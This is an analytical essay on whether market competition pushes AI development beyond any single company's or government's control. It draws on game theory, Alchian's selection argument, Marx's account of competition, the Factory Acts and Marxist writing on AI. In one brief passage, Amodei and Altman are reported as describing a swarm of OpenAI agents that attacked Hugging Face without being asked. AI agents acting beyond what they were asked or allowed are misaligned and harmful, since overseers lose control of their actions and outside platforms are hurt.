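# Whether market competition drives AI development beyond the control of any single actor

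## What is claimed, and what would count as evidence

On 12 September 2026, the leaders of four rival AI companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX, endorsed a slower pace of AI development within nine hours of each other (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). All four companies went on building more capable models. The leaders may not have meant what they said, or they may have lacked the power to act on it, because a company that slows down alone falls behind the others.

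The idea that markets leave even their most powerful participants little choice is much older than AI. Karl Marx argued in the nineteenth century that competition forces factory owners to behave like owners, whatever their personal character. Systems theorists, who study how societies and their parts sustain themselves, described an economy that nobody directs from outside. Accelerationists, a loose group of writers around the British philosopher Nick Land, treated capitalism as something close to an intelligence. Some researchers in AI safety, which aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, have since reached related conclusions from game theory and evolution.

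Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) why the matter had become urgent. He said that AI had begun to do much of the work of building the next generation of AI, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. He added that commercial competition can make such risks worse.

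### What steering means

Steering AI development means deliberately changing its pace, direction or use from what competition would otherwise produce. A company that slows down because its chips arrive late is not steering, nor is one that sells a safer product because customers pay more for it. Some cases fall in between. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had persuaded them to join. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies then took more interest in the practice. Competition for staff prompted that interest, but somebody first had to choose the practice and pay for it, so it seems fair to count this as steering.

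Most of the argument in 2026 was about pace. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, and Amodei said it "does not mean halting model training". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, similarly said that progress would stay rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be" (Huamani, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026). Releasing a new model therefore doesn't prove bad faith. To judge whether a company has paced itself, outsiders would need to know how fast it would have gone otherwise, and they rarely do.

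Direction means which systems companies build, and use means what people may do with them. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives examples that fit both. A company can forgo revenue by refusing to build a facial recognition product that would undermine civil liberties, or accept a worse product by capping the speed of its self-driving cars.

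Stopping AI development altogether is a separate matter. The US senator Bernie Sanders has pushed for a forced pause and a ban on the most advanced AI, while Amodei calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Connor Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, describes a "collective fatalism" in the industry, the belief that if something can be invented, somebody will eventually invent it. If that belief is right, it counts against an indefinite halt, but it leaves open whether the invention arrives three years earlier or later and what its makers have learned by then.

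### Three claims of different strength

The company-level claim is that no single company can slow down or change course without rivals displacing it. Shopkeepers on a street would be in a similar position if they all wanted to close on Sundays. One who closed alone would lose customers to the shop across the road and, if the losses were heavy enough, go out of business.

The town council could order every shop to close, but if customers then drive to the next town, the council loses trade and taxes, which puts it in the shopkeeper's position. According to the system-level claim, no one at any higher level can control AI development either, including governments and coalitions, because they depend on the same process or compete in it themselves.

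Thirty years later, the shops open seven days a week. The original owners have retired, their successors are just as tired, and a visitor might remark that trade itself wants the shops open. The autonomy claim is a serious version of that remark, namely that capital (money or assets that people use to make more money) or the market acts as if it had a goal of its own, which no participant chose.

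Many people at AI companies accept the company-level claim. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), executives and researchers increasingly believe they cannot safely slow the race on their own. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia disagree. Huamani quotes Zuckerberg as saying that every lab has "the ability to take its own actions" to train its models safely, and reports Huang's view that each company should pace itself. A coordinated slowdown might well cost both men's businesses money. But self-interest affects the other side's testimony too. Karpf points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it.

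The system-level claim rests on the facts that governments compete with one another and depend on the companies' spending. The White House declared in its July 2025 plan that "America is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, as quoted in the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). Martin puts the companies' spending at up to a projected 2.5 percent of US GDP in the following year. Askell and colleagues add that AI companies can relocate fairly easily, so a country with strict rules may lose them to a laxer one.

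More than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that "each company—and country" is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Including countries brings the statement closer to the system-level claim, but it still falls well short. The signatories also ask the US government to support an international effort to pace development, which would be pointless if no coalition could succeed. Amodei also thinks the democracies can slow down, but only by roughly the length of their lead over China, which leaves them some room, though perhaps not much.

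Evidence for the company-level claim does not establish the system-level claim. Askell and colleagues ask why drug makers, who also gain from reaching the market early, do not compete by drastically cutting safety. They think the most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and customers have together raised the minimum standard of safety, which no drug company could have done alone. Karpf likewise agrees that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but insists that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because regulation changes what the market rewards.

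Neither claim establishes the autonomy claim, which needs its own evidence. Two countries can trap each other in an arms race because each fears the other, without the race serving the purpose of some third thing. The autonomy claim also does not imply that steering is hopeless, because a process with a steady tendency can still change direction when people change the conditions around it.

### Two companies and a table

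In a collective action problem, each party does better by making one choice whatever the others do, though they would all do better if they all chose differently. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) assigns numbers to the outcomes in the version that supporters of an AI race have in mind. The example mainly concerns states, but the numbers apply equally well to companies. A higher number means a better outcome, and only the order of the numbers matters.

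| | Company B slows | Company B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A slows** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **Company A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing and 2 by racing. A does better by racing in both cases. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by slowing. Both have reasoned correctly, but neither can fix the outcome alone. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Martin thinks the companies see their own situation in much the same way.

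Askell and colleagues give a formula for how A's trust in B affects its choice. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B slowing. Slowing is worth 3*p* to A, and racing is worth 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Slowing is better only if *p* is greater than 2, which is impossible for a probability, so in this table A should race even if it is certain that B will keep its word.

Changing the payoffs has more effect. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is riskier than its supporters admit and that winning may bring less power than they expect. They therefore lower the reward for racing alone from 4 to 3, and the reward when both race from 2 to 1, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only of strict dominance. With the new numbers, racing never does worse than slowing and does better if the other side races, so a company worried about that would still race.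 If the reward for racing alone fell further, to 2, perhaps because of a heavy fine, slowing would be the better choice whenever *p*, the chance that the other side slows, is above one half. Assurances, inspections and a record of kept promises would then matter, because they can raise *p* above that threshold.

The table also shows the race as a single decision, but companies face that decision repeatedly and can respond to a rival's restraint by holding back too. Askell and colleagues expect this repetition to make cooperation easier, though they note that very rapid progress would make the race more like a single round.

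Companies may race because they are trapped or because they prefer to, and the payoffs in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) show how this can depend on the risk they perceive. In each round of that game, two players earn 2 each if both take the unsafe option and 1 each if both play safe, so the round payoffs alone create no dilemma. The dilemma comes from a risk that builds up over the race and can wipe out a player's winnings. Two players who always play safe can expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 each, multiplied by the chance of escaping disaster. The safe pair does better only if the chance of disaster is above about 13 percent. Companies that put the risk lower would race because they preferred to, and an agreement to slow down would not give them anything they wanted. So what executives believe about the danger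 is part of the evidence on whether a collective action problem exists.

### Incentive and selection

The managers described so far have seen the penalty for slowing down and responded to that incentive. Competition can also affect people who don't see the penalty, through selection, where some companies or practices spread and others disappear regardless of what anyone intends.

The classic statement is by the American economist Armen Alchian, in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He argued that firms could come to look well adapted whatever their reasoning was, because those with profits survive and those with losses disappear. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has filling stations. Before long, only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an observer might call them wise, though they were lucky.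 Plants likewise grow on the sunny side of a building without wanting to, because the leaves that happen to get more light grow faster.

Whether competition works through incentives or selection affects who can steer AI development. If it works through incentives, a determined chief executive who is willing to accept the losses can hold out for a while. Under selection, that executive's company shrinks and the industry fills with people of a different temperament. Change is still possible under selection. In Alchian's story, moving the fuel to another road changes the pattern of travel even though no traveller changes course. Whoever places the filling stations is steering, and a government that sets the conditions for selling AI models may be able to do the same. Alchian also observes that the prize in a race goes to "the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf". A company is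 therefore at a disadvantage if it is slower than its rivals, but a whole industry can slow down without being selected against unless there is a faster industry elsewhere.

It is hard to say how much selection has happened in AI so far. Karpf notes that by September 2026 Anthropic had managed only two profitable quarters in a row, so losses alone cannot have determined which developers continued; investors had been deciding that. Survival is also weak evidence of what caused it. Alchian borrows a thought experiment in which two million Parisians pair off to toss coins, each pair playing until the early winner has lost the lead. After ten years of playing eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, by chance alone. With only a handful of frontier developers, one should be slow to conclude that the survivors lasted because they raced.

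### Who the actors are

The dispute is about how much freedom frontier developers have. These are the companies that train the most capable models of their time, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. They need computing power, which cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out, using chips supplied mainly by Nvidia. Google both trains models and rents out computing power.

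Investors decide whether a developer can afford the next model. AI shares fell when the calls for a slowdown came. At the time, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars. Altman postponed OpenAI's offering, citing safety work.

Governments can forbid, fund, buy and tax. When Nolan (2026) wrote *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, the US government had chosen something milder, a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. Nolan describes the framework as the result of a White House meeting with the leading companies.

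Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone can download and run them. These models complicate every plan for control, since nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. According to the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic has warned that AI models could be misused for cyberattacks and biological attacks, but has denied ever advocating a ban on open weights.

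### What each kind of evidence can show

A theory can explain how competition could bind people step by step. Alchian's example of travellers leaving Chicago, who can keep going only on roads with fuel, shows how order can arise without intention, but it can't establish how many such roads there are.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a mathematical model of competing labs, when one lab slows down, its rivals slow down too, but by less. This differs from the two-company table, where a rival has every reason to keep racing. The result holds under the model's assumptions, including that income from customers plays no part in the final prize.

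Experiments can measure the size of an effect, such as how much more risk people take once they have fallen behind. A researcher can change one thing and hold the rest constant, which nobody can do with real companies. But volunteers have no shareholders and may not care much about losing.

Societies have held back profitable technologies before. One such case is enough to refute the claim that this never happens, but it is little evidence of how often it does. People can also disagree about which cases count. In *No True Scotland*, the blogger criticalmaas collects examples of premodern societies whose technology took unexpected paths, argues for being generous about which cases to include, and discusses the objection that they may not be relevant to the modern era.

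The remaining evidence is what companies and governments have done when money and power were at stake, though it is hard to work out why they did it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports Altman's statement that the Hugging Face attack forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. A company can evidently stop for a time, but a pause forced by an emergency is poor evidence that it could choose a long one. David Sacks, a former Trump official, proposed something closer to a proper test when he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If one of them did so for long enough that its rivals could take advantage, and still kept its customers, staff and funding, that would be strong evidence against the company-level claim. The corresponding evidence against the system-level claim would be a binding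 rule that burdens the companies and stays in force despite their objections and competition from abroad.

The autonomy claim is harder to test because almost anything that seems to confirm it could also be explained by many people each following ordinary incentives. The strongest evidence would be if AI development stayed on the same course while the owners, the managers and what they wanted all changed.

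## Marx's argument that competition compels the capitalist

In *Capital Volume One* (1867), Marx expected little to change when one factory owner replaced another. After a long chapter of evidence that English factories overworked children, he wrote that this did not depend on "the good or ill will of the individual capitalist". A kind owner faced the same competitors as a cruel one and would eventually have to run the factory in much the same way. This is the company-level claim, in more detail than most later versions give it. Marx also made a larger claim about capital itself, which readers often confuse with this one.

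### The circuit of capital

Marx starts by distinguishing two ways of using money. A farmer sells corn for £3 and spends the £3 on clothes. Marx writes this as C–M–C (commodity, money, commodity). The farmer wanted clothes and can stop after buying them. A merchant buys 2,000 pounds of cotton for £100 and sells it for £110. This is M–C–M′, where M′ is the original sum plus an increment that Marx calls surplus-value.

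The merchant begins and ends with money, so the trade is pointless unless the second sum is larger. Any reason for turning £100 into £110 is also a reason for turning £110 into more. The farmer's trade ends once the clothes are bought, but the merchant's has no such end point, so Marx concludes that the circulation of capital has no limits. For Marx, money is capital only while it circulates in this way. If the merchant locks the £110 in a chest, it becomes a hoard and stops growing.

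An owner of money becomes a capitalist by making the growth of that money a personal aim. Marx calls such an owner "capital personified", by which he means someone filling a role. A merchant who sells up and spends everything on clothes breaks no economic law, but stops being a capitalist, and somebody else will take over the cotton trade. The circuit therefore shows that a capitalist always has a reason to continue, but it doesn't yet show that anything forces them to.

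### How a cheaper method spreads

The force comes from competition, as Marx shows with an example in old English pence (written d, twelve to the shilling). A worker makes 12 articles in a 12-hour day. Each article uses up 6d of materials and equipment, and labour adds 6d of new value, so it sells for 12d. The worker is paid 60d a day, or 5d an article, which leaves the owner 1d on each article, or 12d a day.

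One owner then finds a way to make 24 articles in the same time. Materials still cost 6d per article, but the day's 72d of new value is now spread over twice as many articles, adding 3d to each. An article made this way is worth 9d, but the going price stays at 12d because everyone else still uses the old method. The innovator has twice as many articles to sell and needs more buyers, so he cuts his price to 10d. His daily surplus still triples. The table shows the calculation for one worker's day. Marx gives the innovator's results, and the results for owners who keep the old method follow from his numbers.

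| | Articles | Price | Sales | Materials | Wages | Left for the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Everyone uses the old method** | 12 | 12d | 144d | 72d | 60d | 12d |
| **Innovator, ahead of the rest** | 24 | 10d | 240d | 144d | 60d | 36d |
| **Rival with the old method, matching 10d** | 12 | 10d | 120d | 72d | 60d | −12d |
| **Everyone uses the new method** | 24 | 9d | 216d | 144d | 60d | 12d |
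| **Last holdout with the old method** | 12 | 9d | 108d | 72d | 60d | −24d |

Each article costs the holdout 11d to make, so at a price of 9d he loses 2d on every one. These losses are ruining him, even though he runs his factory exactly as he did when it was a sound business.

The innovator's advantage doesn't last either. Once every owner uses the new method, each is back to earning 12d a day, but now lays out 17 shillings to earn it instead of 11. The incentives are close to those in the two-company table, and none of the owners has gained. But buyers now pay 9d for something that used to cost 12d. If the owners had agreed to keep the old method, they would have been conspiring against their customers. Restraint among competitors is desirable only if competition harms somebody, and in this example it mostly harms the owners.

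Marx gets the price of 9d from his theory that labour time determines value, which most economists reject, but competition would still compel the capitalist without that theory. A modern economist would expect the price to fall to a little over 9¼d, which would cover the new cost of 8½d plus the old rate of return. The holdout would then lose about 1¾d an article instead of 2d. The argument requires only that rivals adopt the cheaper method, that the price falls with their costs, and that the holdout has no other source of money.

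### The drive to expand and its enforcement

Marx thought that the drive to expand comes from the "inner nature" of capital rather than from competition, which makes each owner feel the drive as an external coercive law. He compares the study of competition to astronomy, where the apparent motions of the planets make sense only to someone who knows their real motions. In his chapter on accumulation, he writes that competition compels the capitalist "to keep constantly extending his capital, in order to preserve it".

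The circuit and competition explain different things, and one explanation can be wrong while the other is right. The circuit explains what owners compete for. Village choirs also compete, and rivalry may make them rehearse harder, but it doesn't oblige them to spend this year's takings on a larger choir. Competition explains why an owner who has had enough can't ease off and keep the business. A sole producer might keep expanding out of habit or greed, but could also take a year off without being ruined.

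The company-level claim requires only competition, but the autonomy claim relies on the drive to accumulate, for which Marx's case is weaker. An owner has no reason within the circuit to stop, but people often stop things for outside reasons. Marx partly concedes this when he says that the owner alone divides the surplus between reinvestment and personal spending, and that the division is a "deliberate act". Early Manchester manufacturers lived like misers, but their successors built brick houses, kept carriages and felt what Marx calls a Faustian conflict between accumulating and enjoying. An owner who can spend a fifth of the surplus on pleasure could presumably spend it on safety. How much an owner can divert depends on how close the competitors are, which the formula M–C–M′ doesn't show.

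### Is capital a subject?

Marx wrote in German that value, as it changes from money into commodities and back, becomes an *automatisches Subjekt*, an "automatic subject". The first English translation uses the milder phrase "automatically active character". Taken literally, the German phrase amounts to the autonomy claim that capital acts and capitalists are its instruments.

The surrounding sentences make a literal reading hard to defend. Marx writes there that value has acquired an "occult quality" of adding to itself, that it "lays golden eggs", and that it relates to its own surplus as God the Father relates to the Son. The language reads as mockery. He closes the chapter by calling M–C–M′ the formula of capital as it appears at first sight, in buying and selling. He later traces the increase to the labour of workers in the factory, so on his account value does not increase by itself.

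Yet Marx can't have thought it was only an illusion, because he also says that value is "in truth" the active factor, and the holdout's losses are real. Michael Heinrich, a German political scientist, observes in his *Introduction to the Three Volumes of Karl Marx's Capital* (2012) that the phrase "automatic subject" is a paradox, because an automaton is lifeless whereas a subject directs what happens. Capital needs a human to direct it, which fits Marx's remark that it has consciousness and a will in the person of the capitalist.

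The phrase is probably a metaphor, partly meant as ridicule, for something Marx did believe about the process as a whole. That process keeps a steady direction that no participant need have chosen, and it has a will only where people in the capitalist's role supply one. This is a modest version of the autonomy claim, since the "end of its own" is an aim attached to a position that one person after another fills. Nick Land later dropped the ridicule and took capital to be an actual intelligence.

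### Postone, Heinrich and Mau on impersonal power

Moishe Postone, a historian at the University of Chicago, took the phrase more seriously than Heinrich did. In *Time, Labor, and Social Domination* (1993) he argued that capital really is the subject of modern history, though a blind one that no class or group embodies. It dominates people impersonally, through the pressure that their own work and trade put on all of them. Postone compares this to a treadmill, and the pence example shows what he means. For a while the innovator's 12-hour day produces more value than anybody else's. When the others catch up, a 12-hour day produces the same 72d of new value as before, but every worker now has to make 24 articles to produce it.

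If Postone is right, removing the capitalists would not stop the treadmill. Nesbitt (2017), in *Marx After Marxism*, follows him in arguing that the anticapitalist revolutions of the twentieth century never escaped the "universal compulsion to valorize value", or make value grow. In 1939 the Soviet Communist Party set the goal of overtaking the leading capitalist countries in production per head. This fits Postone's theory and an ordinary arms race about equally well. The economy kept the same direction after the owners had gone, which seems to be the kind of evidence the autonomy claim requires, but the Soviet Union also had armed rivals, and a government that fears invasion has its own reasons to build steelworks.

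Heinrich draws the more practical lesson that criticizing capitalists for greed is pointless, because owners who stop pursuing profit go bankrupt. In *The Mute Compulsion of Economic Relations*, Mau (2021) places both men among the writers who stressed that this domination falls on people of every class, and then asks how it works.

Søren Mau, a Danish philosopher, compares three forms of power. Violence threatens the body, ideology shapes what people believe, and economic power changes people's surroundings so that they must comply to live. Marx used the phrase "mute compulsion" for the position of workers, who must sell their labour, even without the threat of violence, because they have no land or tools. Mau adds the "horizontal" relations between competitors to these "vertical" relations between classes. *Capitalism Makes Everyone Bend to Its Will, Rich and Poor Alike* (Mau, 2023) can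 therefore include capitalists among those whom capital compels. In *The Despotism of Subsumption* (2023), Mau calls the boss's authority at work "merely the form of appearance of the impersonal power of capital".

Marx's description of the capitalist as "merely" a cog in a social mechanism seems too strong. A worker who refuses to go along may lose food and rent, while an owner who refuses may lose the firm but can usually retire on what is left of it. Competition therefore constrains the role of capitalist more than the person in it. Much of its effect comes from replacing owners who refuse, which is closer to selection than to command. That would explain why firms end up behaving alike even though the people who run them can still refuse.

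### Fewer and larger firms

Marx expected competition to reduce the number of competitors. He called the growth of each capital through reinvested profit concentration, and the joining of existing capitals through merger, purchase or ruin centralisation. Centralisation is much faster because it only changes who owns existing wealth, and Marx remarked that the world would still have no railways without it. Larger firms usually produce more cheaply and so beat smaller ones, and credit helps them buy what is left of those firms. In the pence example, once every worker makes 24 articles, either buyers take twice as many or some producers go out of business. Marx adds in *Capital Vol. III Part III* that a falling rate of profit speeds up the takeover of small owners by large ones.

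Marxists have disagreed ever since about whether the compulsion weakens when only a few giant firms remain. The American economists Paul Baran and Paul Sweezy argued in *Monopoly Capital* (1966) that giant corporations had largely stopped undercutting one another's prices, because each knew the others would match any cut and all would lose. That removes the step in Marx's example that ruins the holdout. Baran and Sweezy also expected such firms to introduce new techniques more slowly, to avoid making their existing plant worthless. But they thought the giants were still constrained, because these firms competed through advertising, new models and lower costs, and pursued profit at least as systematically as the old family firms had.

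Defenders of Marx's argument reply that competition never depended on a large number of firms. Palermo argues in *Competition* (2017) that it develops as capital develops, rather than fading as firms grow. Anwar Shaikh's *Capitalism* (2016) likewise describes large companies competing by cutting costs and prices. He thinks theories of monopoly compare these companies to a textbook market of tiny firms that never existed.

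A Marxist could also argue that a monopolist still has capital's drive to expand. That may be true, but it abandons the claim that competition compels the firm, because a firm without rivals can slow down without losing 2d on every article. The number of firms matters less than whether anybody else can take a slow firm's customers or funding. Restraint is easier to arrange among a few firms. But on Baran and Sweezy's account, the giant firms held back on price and kept competing in other ways, so frontier developers that agreed to slow down in one respect might well race harder in another.

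### Firms that run at a loss

The holdout in Marx's example goes under because his costs exceed his price and he has no other money. Frontier developers such as Anthropic have also charged less than their costs for years without going under, so the example may not apply to them at all.

Competition in the product market may not compel the holdout if an investor covers his loss of 24d a day, since that can keep him in business indefinitely. But the investor has put in money (M) and expects a larger sum back (M′), so the holdout is still under pressure to produce a return and has to fear losing the next round of funding. This pressure is looser than that of a price. Every producer faces the same price of 9d, whereas investors can disagree about a company's prospects, and some may fund a cautious company if they expect it to win. Marx noticed something similar among the capitalists of his day,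 who had to live extravagantly because a show of wealth brought them credit.

By covering one firm's losses, investors can also strengthen the compulsion on its competitors. An article costs 8½d to make with the new method. If a firm's investors will accept a loss of ½d on each article, it can sell at 8d, and rivals that match this price lose money even if they use the best method available.

### What the Factory Acts changed

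Some of Marx's best evidence that no single capitalist could resist competition came from capitalists themselves. Messrs. Cooksley, nail and chain makers in Bristol, adopted the factory rules voluntarily, and neighbouring works then lured their boys to keep working there after six in the evening. Marx reports that Simpson, a London paper-box maker, told a government commission he would sign any petition for a law. He said he felt restless at night after closing, worried that others were working later and taking his orders.

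Agreements between owners were little more effective. In 1863, 26 Staffordshire pottery firms, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, asked Parliament to limit children's hours because they did not believe any agreement among manufacturers would work. Marx also describes a pact among Blackburn mill owners to run short hours for a fixed period ending in 1871. The wealthier firms used the lull to expand at the expense of the small ones. The small employers then begged their own workers to agitate for a nine-hour day and promised them money for the campaign.

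For decades, labour laws did little to restrain mill owners. Parliament passed five between 1802 and 1833 but voted no money to enforce them. The Factory Act of 1833 limited the hours of children and young people, but mill owners moved them between shifts so that inspectors couldn't tell how long anybody had worked. Owners who obeyed the law complained to Parliament about competition from those who didn't. After the Ten Hours Act of 1847, one inspector brought ten prosecutions and won the magistrates' support in only one. In Stockport, a mill owner sitting as a magistrate acquitted another man of running an illegal shift system, then promptly introduced the same system in his own mill. In 1850 a high court ruling left the Act practically useless. Workers held threatening meetings, and later that year Parliament ended the shift system by requiring that women and young people work only between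 six in the morning and six in the evening.

The rules worked much better than the owners had predicted. The pottery owners had protested especially loudly that compliance was technically impossible. Parliament brought them under the Act in 1864, and Marx writes that every "impossibility" had vanished within sixteen months. They found better ways to prepare clay and dry the ware, their costs did not rise, and exports in 1865 exceeded the average of the previous three years by £138,628.

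Foreign competition did not undo the law either. Mill owners had claimed that Britain could keep its industrial supremacy only if they got round the ten-hour limit. A factory inspector reported in 1855 that Prussian factory hands worked at least ten hours a week longer than English ones, but the regulated English industries still grew remarkably between 1853 and 1860. This is evidence against the simplest version of the system-level claim, which is that a country restraining its own companies must lose out to one that doesn't. Britain did have a long industrial lead, though, so it could lose some ground without falling behind. Amodei thinks the democracies also have a lead over China, but a shorter one.

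Marx called factory legislation society's "first conscious and methodical reaction" to the way production had developed by itself, so he thought the law could steer production. He attributed the legislation to pressure from people who had no mills to lose, rather than to lawmakers' wisdom. Organised workers had fought for it for decades, and Tory landowners helped them because they wanted revenge on the manufacturers for the repeal of the Corn Laws, the tariffs that had kept grain prices high.

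Marx also saw that the Factory Acts left much unregulated. Owners who could no longer lengthen the working day made the work more intense and bought more machinery, and Nesbitt reports Postone's view that workers' victories of this kind drive capital's development. Small workshops could not afford the changes, so the Acts hastened the growth of large firms. English doctors agreed that each worker needed at least 500 cubic feet of air, but Parliament never required it. Marx thought this was because the cost would have ruined thousands of small employers at once and threatened the basis of capitalist production.

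## Marxist accounts of AI, and their dispute over who holds power

Marxist writing about AI usually starts from *The Fragment on Machines*, a passage in Marx's 1858 notebooks about where the mill owners' growing use of machinery might lead. Some Marxists think it describes capitalism destroying itself through automation, while others think it describes a capitalism that no longer needs workers.

### The Fragment on Machines

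Marx writes that in an automatic factory the machine has the skill that a worker with a hand tool once used to shape the material, and the workers watch over it as its "conscious linkages". They don't possess the science that went into building the machine, so they experience that science as their employer's power. The knowledge society has built up is "absorbed into capital, as opposed to labour". A translator who now corrects the output of a model trained on other translators' work would probably recognise this description.

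A few pages later Marx makes a different argument. As industry comes to depend on science, output depends less on hours worked. But capital still measures wealth in labour time, because in Marx's theory only labour creates the value from which profit comes. Capital therefore keeps reducing the labour that its profit depends on. Eventually labour time can no longer measure wealth, "production based on exchange value breaks down", and people have free time to develop themselves.

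Left accelerationists take this as a forecast and want to speed up automation because they expect it to move society beyond capitalism. The rival reading gives more weight to the earlier pages, where machinery increases capital's control over workers while making capital less dependent on them.

The text is a weak basis for either reading. It was not published until 1939, and Spence argues in *Marx against Marx* that it is mainly about fixed capital (machinery and other lasting equipment) and inconsistent with the rest of Marx's thought. The optimists emphasize the phrase "general intellect", which Marx used only here. Pasquinelli, in *On the origins of Marx's general intellect*, connects it with a British campaign for mass education in the 1820s. Marx also says that machinery would still be useful if it stopped being capital, just as gold would if it stopped being money. The power of machinery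 over workers therefore depends on who owns it and on what terms people work with it.

Marx also argued that equipment loses value while it stands idle, so continuous production increasingly becomes "an externally compelling condition" as a business acquires more equipment. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion on chips that will be obsolete in five years. Each idle year wastes about $2 billion, even if every competitor has stopped too. This makes a complete halt expensive, but it is a weaker objection to slowing down, because chips that aren't training a new model can serve customers of the old one.

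### A capitalism that no longer needs people

*Inhuman Power* (Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff, 2019) takes the darker reading furthest. The three media scholars argue against both Marxists who dismissed AI as hype and those who welcomed it. In DigiLabour's *Dyer-Witheford: AI Capitalism* (2019), Dyer-Witheford says the result of AI may be that "capital becomes free from the human", rather than that people become free from capital, as they might hope.

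Their argument starts from what Marx called the general conditions of production, such as roads, canals and railways, which all kinds of businesses rely on. The largest AI companies want to sell AI as something businesses rely on in the same way. Andrew Ng, who had led AI research at Google and Baidu, called it "the new electricity". Once a firm's rivals all use AI, the firm has to use it too, just as a Victorian manufacturer had to use the railway. The competition that compels Marx's factory owner would then spread AI to businesses that never wanted it. Their workers would become easier to replace and, if machines came to match all human abilities, unnecessary.

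In 2019 Dyer-Witheford told DigiLabour that AI with human-level general intelligence was still science fiction. The last step of the argument is less remote now that, as Amodei says, AI does much of the work of building its successors. But a company that uses AI to write its software still has human owners and mostly human customers.

In the book's chapter on "perfect machines", Atle Mikkola Kjøsen asks whether capitalism could run without human workers by Marx's own rules. Marx defined labour-power as the mental and physical abilities a person uses in producing things. A machine that could learn any job would have equivalent abilities, but Marx also required a particular social position. Wage workers own their capacity to work and must sell it because they have no other way to live. A slave may work as hard, but the owner counts the slave as equipment. An AI would have to be in the wage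 worker's position, perhaps selling its labour to pay for electricity and hardware. Kjøsen argues that such an AI could create surplus value as a human worker does, and that accumulation could continue without people. Khreiche's *Book Review* (2020) describes the book's subject as a capitalist project "beyond and without human involvement".

Pluto Press' summary of *Inhuman Power* calls AI on its current course an "ultimate weapon for capital" and says only a communist revolution can prevent this outcome. Dyer-Witheford sounds less certain in the interview. He lists seven kinds of current conflict, including warehouse workers resisting management by algorithm, engineers protesting against military contracts, and campaigns against tech companies' plans to control city data. He favors slower economic growth and democratic control of research, though he says this is his personal opinion. These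 changes would amount to steering AI development, but they would require powers over investment and research that no AI regulator has.

### Whether only people create value

Many Marxists would reject Kjøsen's conclusion because they believe that only human labour creates value. Ian Wright defends this belief in Cosmonaut's *Why Machines Don't Create Value* (2021) by appealing to human abilities. In a follow-up in the same magazine, he says that humans have "universal causal powers" and machines only particular ones. He imagines robot taxi drivers clever enough to notice new markets. People could still reprogram them, or scrap them and invent another form of transport, so he thinks new surplus value would still come from people. This argument relies on a claim about what machines can't do, which gets harder to defend as AI systems take over the design of other AI systems.

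Cosmonaut's *The Relevance of Marx's Value Theory in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) replies that Marx never argued this way, and that he mocked the idea of labour's "supernatural creative power". Value can instead be understood as a relation between people who exchange the products of their work. On that view, a machine creates no value, however clever it is. Marx quotes the radical economist Thomas Hodgskin, who said that a road-builder may share profits with the road's users but the road itself cannot. No advance in AI could refute this version of the theory, but it is also of little use for working out how much money a firm staffed by robots would make. Cockshott and Renaud (2016) defend the theory empirically, arguing that labour matches prices better than any other commodity does. But their evidence comes from economies full of human workers, so it can't settle what would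 happen in an economy without them.

The dispute over whether AI creates value in Marx's sense matters less for steering AI development than its prominence suggests. A company choosing between AI and staff compares their costs, regardless of which creates value. If its rivals make the cheaper choice, it faces the same pressure as the factory owner who could not sell at 9d. The theory does add a prediction about profits once everyone has automated.

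### Falling profits and the AI boom

Jacobin's *What Marx Can Tell Us About Artificial Intelligence*, published in July 2026, begins with that prediction. Marx's rate of profit is *s*/(*c* + *v*), where *s* is surplus value, *c* is spending on equipment and materials, and *v* is spending on wages. A firm that spends 80 on equipment and 20 on wages, and makes a surplus of 20, has a profit rate of 20 percent. If it automates until equipment costs 98 and its remaining workers add only 2 of new value, the surplus cannot exceed 2, or about 2 percent of spending, even if they work for nothing. Full automation would reduce the return to zero, and capitalists don't invest for a return of zero, so it would seem to end capitalism without anyone having decided to.

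But equipment also becomes cheaper when machines make it. If the 98 fell to 10, the same surplus of 2 would again be a return of 20 percent. Marx listed cheaper equipment among the forces that hold profits up. The result depends on whether the cost of equipment falls faster than the amount of human labour, which the formula doesn't determine.

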